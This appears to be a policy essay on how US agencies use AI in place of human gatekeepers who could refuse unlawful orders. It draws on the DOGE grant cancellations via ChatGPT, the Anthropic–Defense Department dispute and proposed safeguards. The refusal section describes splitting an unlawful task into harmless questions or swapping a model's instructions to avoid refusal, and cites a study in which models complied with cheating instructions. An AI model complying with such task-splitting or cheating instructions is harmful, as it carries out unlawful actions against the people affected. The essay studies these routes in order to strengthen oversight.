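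An agency may be able to avoid the difficulty by giving the work to an AI system and leaving the authority with a person. *Offices and Administrative Delegations* (2024), a law review article, argues that Congress may let officers delegate duties, even broadly, to agents who act on their behalf, because this does not create a new office. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, one officer could be formally responsible for thousands of automated decisions. The article also argues that the delegation ends when the officer's post becomes vacant, because the agent no longer has anyone to act for. On that view, an agency could not dismiss an officer, leave her post empty and let an AI system continue under her authority.

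DOGE cancelled humanities grants with the help of ChatGPT. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon found the cancellations unconstitutional and concluded that the DOGE officials had no authority to direct them, according to JBizNews' *Judge Issues Scathing 143 Page Ruling Against DOGE for Using ChatGPT* (2026). Ascher, in *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, reads the decision as a warning against handing regulatory decisions to language models. The finding about authority is narrower, because it concerned the people who gave the orders. It would not stop an official with that authority from using the same tool.

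Requiring a signature also does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgment, because the official who signs may receive 200 recommendations a day and have no time to examine them. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that civil servants can cite an AI system's output to justify their actions, much as they cite rules and precedents. In the model, this official still holds the fourth post, but her chance of refusing an unlawful order may be close to zero.

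The requirement still has value because it leaves a person who can be questioned in court and may be personally liable. It protects best when a statute names the officer, few others can take her place, and she has time to review the case herself. None of these conditions held for the motion in the Adams case, which any of several lawyers could sign.

### Job protection after automation

An agency can automate an official's task without first making her at-will. Chapter 75 protects her job, grade and pay, but not her duties. The payments official could stay in his office at the same salary while an AI system approves the payments. If he has nothing left to do, the agency can abolish his post in a layoff. Civil service law protects an official's employment, but it protects her control over a decision only because the government has, until now, needed a person to make it.

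At-will employment could nevertheless make automation easier. The converted officials include information technology chiefs, procurement officers and lawyers, who help decide what software an agency buys, which data it can use and whether the arrangement is legal. One of these officials can now lose her job for saying that a system is not ready or that using it would break the law. This may be only a side effect of the schedule, but it would help a president who wanted to automate quickly.

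When an agency automates only some of the approvals an order needs, job protection becomes more valuable for the officials who still give the rest. Suppose an unlawful order needs four approvals, and losing job protection lowers one official's chance of refusing from 30 to 10 percent. If the other three approvals also come from people, each with a 30 percent chance of refusing, the order's chance of passing rises from 24 to 31 percent. If they come from AI systems that never refuse, it rises from 70 to 90 percent, and a superior has only one person left to dismiss.

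Once AI systems handle all approvals, protecting the officials who used to give them does nothing to stop an order. Job protection then matters for the people who write the systems' instructions, keep the logs and can switch the systems off. A law that protected only the old posts would not cover them, and some of them will work for private suppliers, where chapters 43 and 75 do not apply.

Schneier and Sanders fear that AI will make government too easy to change, but some conservatives fear the opposite. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* agrees with Trump that the bureaucracy is slow and unaccountable, but objects to his administration's growing use of automation as a remedy. Both fears could be justified, because an AI system may be easy to give new instructions but very hard to do without once the staff who knew the work have left.

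Replacing officials with AI would be harder to undo than Schedule Policy/Career. A new president could return 8,000 posts to their old status with one order, and most of the people in them might still be there. If an AI system had done an office's work for several years, the president would have to recruit and train a new staff while the system kept running. He would also give up a tool that would follow his instructions from his first day.

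## How far agencies use AI and what could still refuse

By late 2026, US agencies used AI mainly to advise officials and draft documents. They rarely described it as making final decisions, but in at least one large case officials adopted its answers with almost no review. If an agency gave a gatekeeper's task to AI, the model, the company supplying it, the person who signs, or an auditor or judge could still refuse.

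### What the official inventory shows

Agencies report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) every year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, up 105 percent from 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69 percent because it starts from a higher 2024 total. Some of the growth comes only from fuller reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

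Many of these systems are not yet in use. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the projects for which agencies gave a stage were pilots or at an earlier stage. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and whatever the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) did with AI, so it probably misses some of the most consequential uses.

Most descriptions of agencies' AI uses are about a sentence long, which makes it hard to tell a harmless use from a dangerous one. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, give the example of a system the Bureau of Prisons is developing to predict misconduct by new inmates. Prisons have used statistics for this purpose for decades, so whether AI makes the practice worse depends on details the bureau has not disclosed.

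Some tools check whether an agency's work follows the president's orders. The part of the Department of Health and Human Services that runs programs for children and families has two that look for grants and position descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has suggested using AI more widely to keep management consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". This is an early and much simpler version of the presidential control that Rozenshtein predicted.

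### Rules, grants, contracts and benefits

In December 2025, the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. Employees told ProPublica that the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, and one of them concluded that their job would be to proofread. The department's general counsel later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". The demonstration draft apparently lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part with legal force. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

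The government came closest to letting AI decide when it cancelled humanities grants in April 2025. DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related to DEI. It flagged 1,057 of 1,163, according to Fortune (2026). One was for an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, PBS reported. Judge Colleen McMahon found that there had been no "meaningful review" of ChatGPT's reasons, according to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants in all, so hundreds must have been cancelled on some other basis.

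Contracting is a milder example. Before awarding a contract, an officer has to check that the company is fit to receive it, partly by searching two government databases. The General Services Administration's *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), a guide to cutting and automating work, describes a software bot that collects the results, while the officer still evaluates the company. The guide estimates that the bot would take 160 hours to develop and save 4,000 hours of work a year.

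Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process benefit claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat, said some employees had reported that the AI tools produced incorrect information. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, has given AI more autonomy. Its chief information officer said nearly 200 AI agents were already running on their own (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*).

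| Work | Role of AI | Connection with lost staff |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation rules | Drafts | The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers |
| Health and Human Services grants | Advises, by flagging conflicts with orders | Unclear |
| Humanities grants | Formally advised, but in effect decided many cases | DOGE went around the agency's usual review process |
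| Contractor checks | Collects records for an officer who decides | Part of a program for coping with smaller staffs |
| Veterans' benefits | Assists claims processors | The department denies any plan to replace them |
| Military logistics | Acts without step-by-step supervision | Unclear |

### The work that departed staff left behind

According to the GSA guide, published in June 2026, agencies have been "right-sizing their workforces" and now have to deal with the work that remains. Its sample goals for an automation project include targets for reducing staff and contractors. Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) quotes GSA's deputy administrator describing the aim as moving employees from repetitive tasks to more useful ones. An agency can do both. The guide's main example is GSA's own finance office, which shrank from 450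 to 343 people between 2018 and 2020 under a hiring freeze, while the share of funds it certified on time rose from 87.7 to 95.9 percent.

The finance office also abolished some second reviews of financial work because they were redundant and had not found any discrepancies. That may have been sensible, though people may make fewer mistakes when they expect someone to check their work. If an agency abolishes a gatekeeper's check, it needs neither a compliant successor nor an AI system to perform it.

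Staff cuts can also hinder automation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for some of the staff losses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), FedScoop reported. But the Government Accountability Office found that the cuts had removed many of the people who ran the agency's AI. The IRS's chief technology officer had suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left, according to The Washington Times (2026).

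Agencies may respond to such shortages by supervising AI less. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an information technology manager at the Department of Agriculture, who called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He also wanted AI agents to have minimal access and constant monitoring. An adviser at the border agency disagreed with him at the same event. Both officials were giving their own opinions, not government policy, but many depleted offices must feel the pressure Rojas described.

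In these examples, people leave for many reasons and managers look to software to cover the work. None of the examples shows an agency dismissing an official for refusing an order and then giving her task to AI.

### How much of an official's work models can do

AI has become much better at professional work in a short time. The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 by Mazeika and colleagues, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent that month, but that result is too old to describe current models. At the October 2026 event where Rojas spoke, Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said many AI tools had "improved dramatically over the last year".

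Agencies' own estimates vary widely. Will reported that Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated that the department's chatbot saves people an average of about two hours a week, or about a twentieth of a 40-hour week. The presenter at the Transportation Department put Gemini's share of rule-writing far higher, but he was promoting the tool. The two estimates also measure different things, since a chatbot may save little time in ordinary use even if it could do much more.

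None of these figures measures the legal judgment a gatekeeper needs, so a model might do excellent freelance work and still cancel the grants as instructed. A freelance client says what he wants, and anyone can inspect the result. The grants official has to notice that an order conflicts with a statute no one has mentioned, decide how sure she is, and tell a superior who would prefer not to hear it.

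Current models could probably do a large part of her reading and drafting, but an agency that cares about accuracy would still need someone to check their work. An agency that does not care can skip the checking and use much weaker models. The version of ChatGPT that DOGE used in 2025 was far weaker than the models of late 2026, and its mistakes did not stop the cancellations. The limits of AI mostly constrain agencies that want good work, so they protect lawful, careful administration less than one might hope.

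### Refusal by the model

OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to avoid illegal acts, so a model might refuse an unlawful instruction from an agency. Tests of how current models respond to realistic unlawful government orders are hard to find. The nearest useful experiment is in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues. Participants who could earn more by misreporting a die roll, or their income in a tax game, had another person or a language model report for them. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models complied far more often than the human delegates did. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat reduced their cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

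The models in that experiment are now old, and lying about a die roll is very different from cancelling a grant. But the experiment compared people and AI under the same instructions, which is the comparison an agency makes when it automates a gatekeeper's post. The result also suggests that a ban is worth having, though an agency that writes the system's instructions can leave the ban out.

The humanities grants show another way around a refusal, which is to split an unlawful task into harmless questions without changing the model. ChatGPT classified the grants for a purpose that a judge later found unconstitutional, but it was asked only whether a project related to DEI, which is legal to answer. A career official in the same office would have known what the list was for, while the model received one short description at a time. An agency can also rewrite the instructions or pick another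 model, and the developer can train a special version without the tendency to refuse.

A good test would give models whole government tasks, including the statutes and any lawyer's opinion, with lawful and unlawful versions of the same order. It would count both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance, and would show whether real models approach the two-thirds refusal rate required in the earlier illustration.

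### Refusal by the supplier

A company can refuse through its terms of use, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not drop them.

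The next day, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and some others up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label.

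The administration argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a private company should not have a veto. That is a strong argument, since no one elected Anthropic. The company answered that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that its models were not reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement. Both sides could also cite the freedom to choose whom they do business with.

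The supplier has one advantage over a career official as a check on unlawful orders. Anthropic could keep operating and challenge the government in court after losing the contract, whereas a dismissed official usually has to find another job first. The six-month allowance also shows that a supplier has some leverage once an agency depends on its product.

A supplier's refusal works best for whole categories of use that the contract names in advance. The supplier may never learn about a particular order, especially if the agency gets the model through another contractor. Brookings mentions press reports that the military, through a contract with the data company Palantir, used Claude in its attack on Venezuela. An agency can also easily get around a refusal while competitors are willing to sell, and it doesn't need a supplier's continuing consent if it runs a model with published weights on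 its own computers.

Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72 percent of the government's deployed AI uses for which agencies reported who built the system. Contractors' terms of use therefore matter well beyond the military, although most agencies could easily replace a supplier that objected to a minor use.

### The remaining signatory

The agency's chairperson signed the termination notices for the humanities grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. But McMahon found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end. Those officials did not hold the proper office to make that choice, and they made it with the help of a chatbot.

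Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI with the ministers of imperial China to explain how someone can keep the authority to sign but lose control over the decision. The emperor always kept the right to decide, but he could not read everything, so the people who sorted his documents and drafted his replies gained much of the real power. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers ended up choosing which reports the emperor saw first. An official who receives an AI system's summary and a finished draft is in a position similar to the emperor's, because approving the draft takes a minute and reconstructing the file takes a day. If the system summarizes only the case against each grant, she has little reason to refuse.

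Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. He suggests that such governments may deal with failures internally, out of public view. They may also make fewer mistakes, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

A superior can dismiss a signatory, which is quickest if her post is in Schedule Policy/Career, or leave her in place and send her more cases than she can read. Rojas's complaint about resources suggests that the overload may happen without anyone intending it.

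McMahon's ruling gives officials who sign decisions a reason to be careful. The government had argued that any discrimination in the classifications was ChatGPT's doing. She replied that "there is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", so officials cannot escape responsibility by blaming the tool. Fear of a lawsuit was part of why Lebryk hesitated at the Treasury, and the ruling helps preserve that fear when AI has prepared the decision.

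### Auditors, inspectors and courts

An outside body cannot normally stop an order before it takes effect, but it can expose or reverse it. In the humanities case, that took the grant recipients more than a year. The notices went out in early April 2025, and McMahon ruled in May 2026. Lawyers for the plaintiffs had questioned the DOGE staff under oath that January, according to transcripts posted by ACLS, one of the groups that sued. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have learned what DOGE asked ChatGPT.

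The president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in 2025. He cannot dismiss federal judges or the head of GAO, so they are far more secure than anyone inside an agency. But judges can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case, and a person who does not know that AI helped reject her application is unlikely to sue. GAO's auditors need records and employees who can explain them, so staff cuts at an agency can weaken an audit even when GAO itself is not cut. The IRS's research unit alone had lost 63 people who worked on AI.

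### Proposed safeguards

An existing government rule that could serve as a foundation requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. But Brookings found that the 2025 inventory was missing some of the required information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use.

Agencies also decide for themselves which systems count as high-impact. A system qualifies only if it is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies exempted 110 uses that would otherwise have qualified. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not need the stricter treatment, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

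This definition creates a problem for the most popular safeguard, a required human signature. An agency can avoid the tests by citing the person who signs as proof that AI is not the principal basis for its decision. A cursory human sign-off could therefore leave people worse off than no sign-off at all. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

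A signature requirement would work better if it named the responsible officer, limited her caseload and gave her the original file as well as the summary. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* adds that people who work with an AI system must be able to verify that it works correctly. It also warns that using the same system everywhere would reduce the variety of moral outlooks among officials, and that this variety helps a bureaucracy question bad instructions. Several officials with separate systems would therefore be a stronger check than several who share one.

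Law-following AI, proposed by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, would refuse illegal instructions, as officials could before their work was automated. Agency leaders could override that refusal by changing the system's instructions, unless the supplier trained it into the model or someone outside the agency controlled a second system that checked the first. Congress would also have to specify whose interpretation of the law the system follows, because a system that accepted every opinion from the agency's general counsel would have stopped very little in the cases of 2025.

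Requiring logs is less ambitious and probably easier to enact. A useful log would record the instructions, the evidence the system retrieved, the draft it produced and any changes a person made. Inspectors and courts would need access without the agency's permission, and the agency must not be able to delete entries. People also need to know that there is information they can request. Sanders and Schneier point to France, where a 2016 law requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them, to release the algorithm on request and to let them appeal to a human reviewer. Canada requires agencies to publish an assessment of an automated system's risks.

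### Oversight that the next administration inherits

Good procedures can also help a later government that wants to abuse them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that agencies can use AI lawfully only if they turn vague legal limits into stable tests that a proposed action passes or fails. Those tests expose open violations, but a new administration can keep submitting versions of a doubtful policy until it learns which wording passes. Human reviewers would give differing answers, and some might talk to the press.

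Peterson's mathematical model includes the chance ρ that a given version passes and would seriously weaken a legal limit, and the chance ψ that it stays in force long enough to matter. If leaders can try M versions in each of N parts of the government, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 - (1 - ρψ)^(M × N)

As an invented example, suppose ρ is 4 percent and ψ is 50 percent, so each attempt has a 2 percent chance of lasting success. With 50 attempts in each of three agencies, the chance of at least one success is 95 percent. If a rule allows only five attempts in each agency, that chance falls to 26 percent. If courts instead act faster and halve ψ, but leaders can still make all 50 attempts in each agency, the chance falls only to 78 percent.

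In the full model, standardizing procedures at first reduces the danger, because open abuse becomes easier to detect. Beyond some point, more standardization can increase the danger, because leaders learn more from each attempt. Peterson therefore distinguishes records that outsiders can inspect, which reduce risk, from uniform approval tests that insiders can practice on. He recommends limiting how many versions leaders may submit, separating reviewers from the people who carry out the policy, and making decisions quicker to challenge and reverse.

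The argument is plausible, but it is a formal model without data, and its conclusion depends on assuming that stable tests are easier to exploit. The danger could shrink if clearer rules also left fewer doubtful cases. DOGE did not need to learn the limits of any review procedure, since it bypassed the one the humanities agency had. Peterson's warning applies more to a patient administration that wants its actions to survive in court.

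Some tools now in use could pass easily from one president to another. A system that searches grants for conflicts with Trump's orders could search for conflicts with his successor's once someone replaced the list of orders. Peterson expects later governments to dismantle only parts of such systems, even if they distrust them, because agencies will by then depend on the systems for their daily work.
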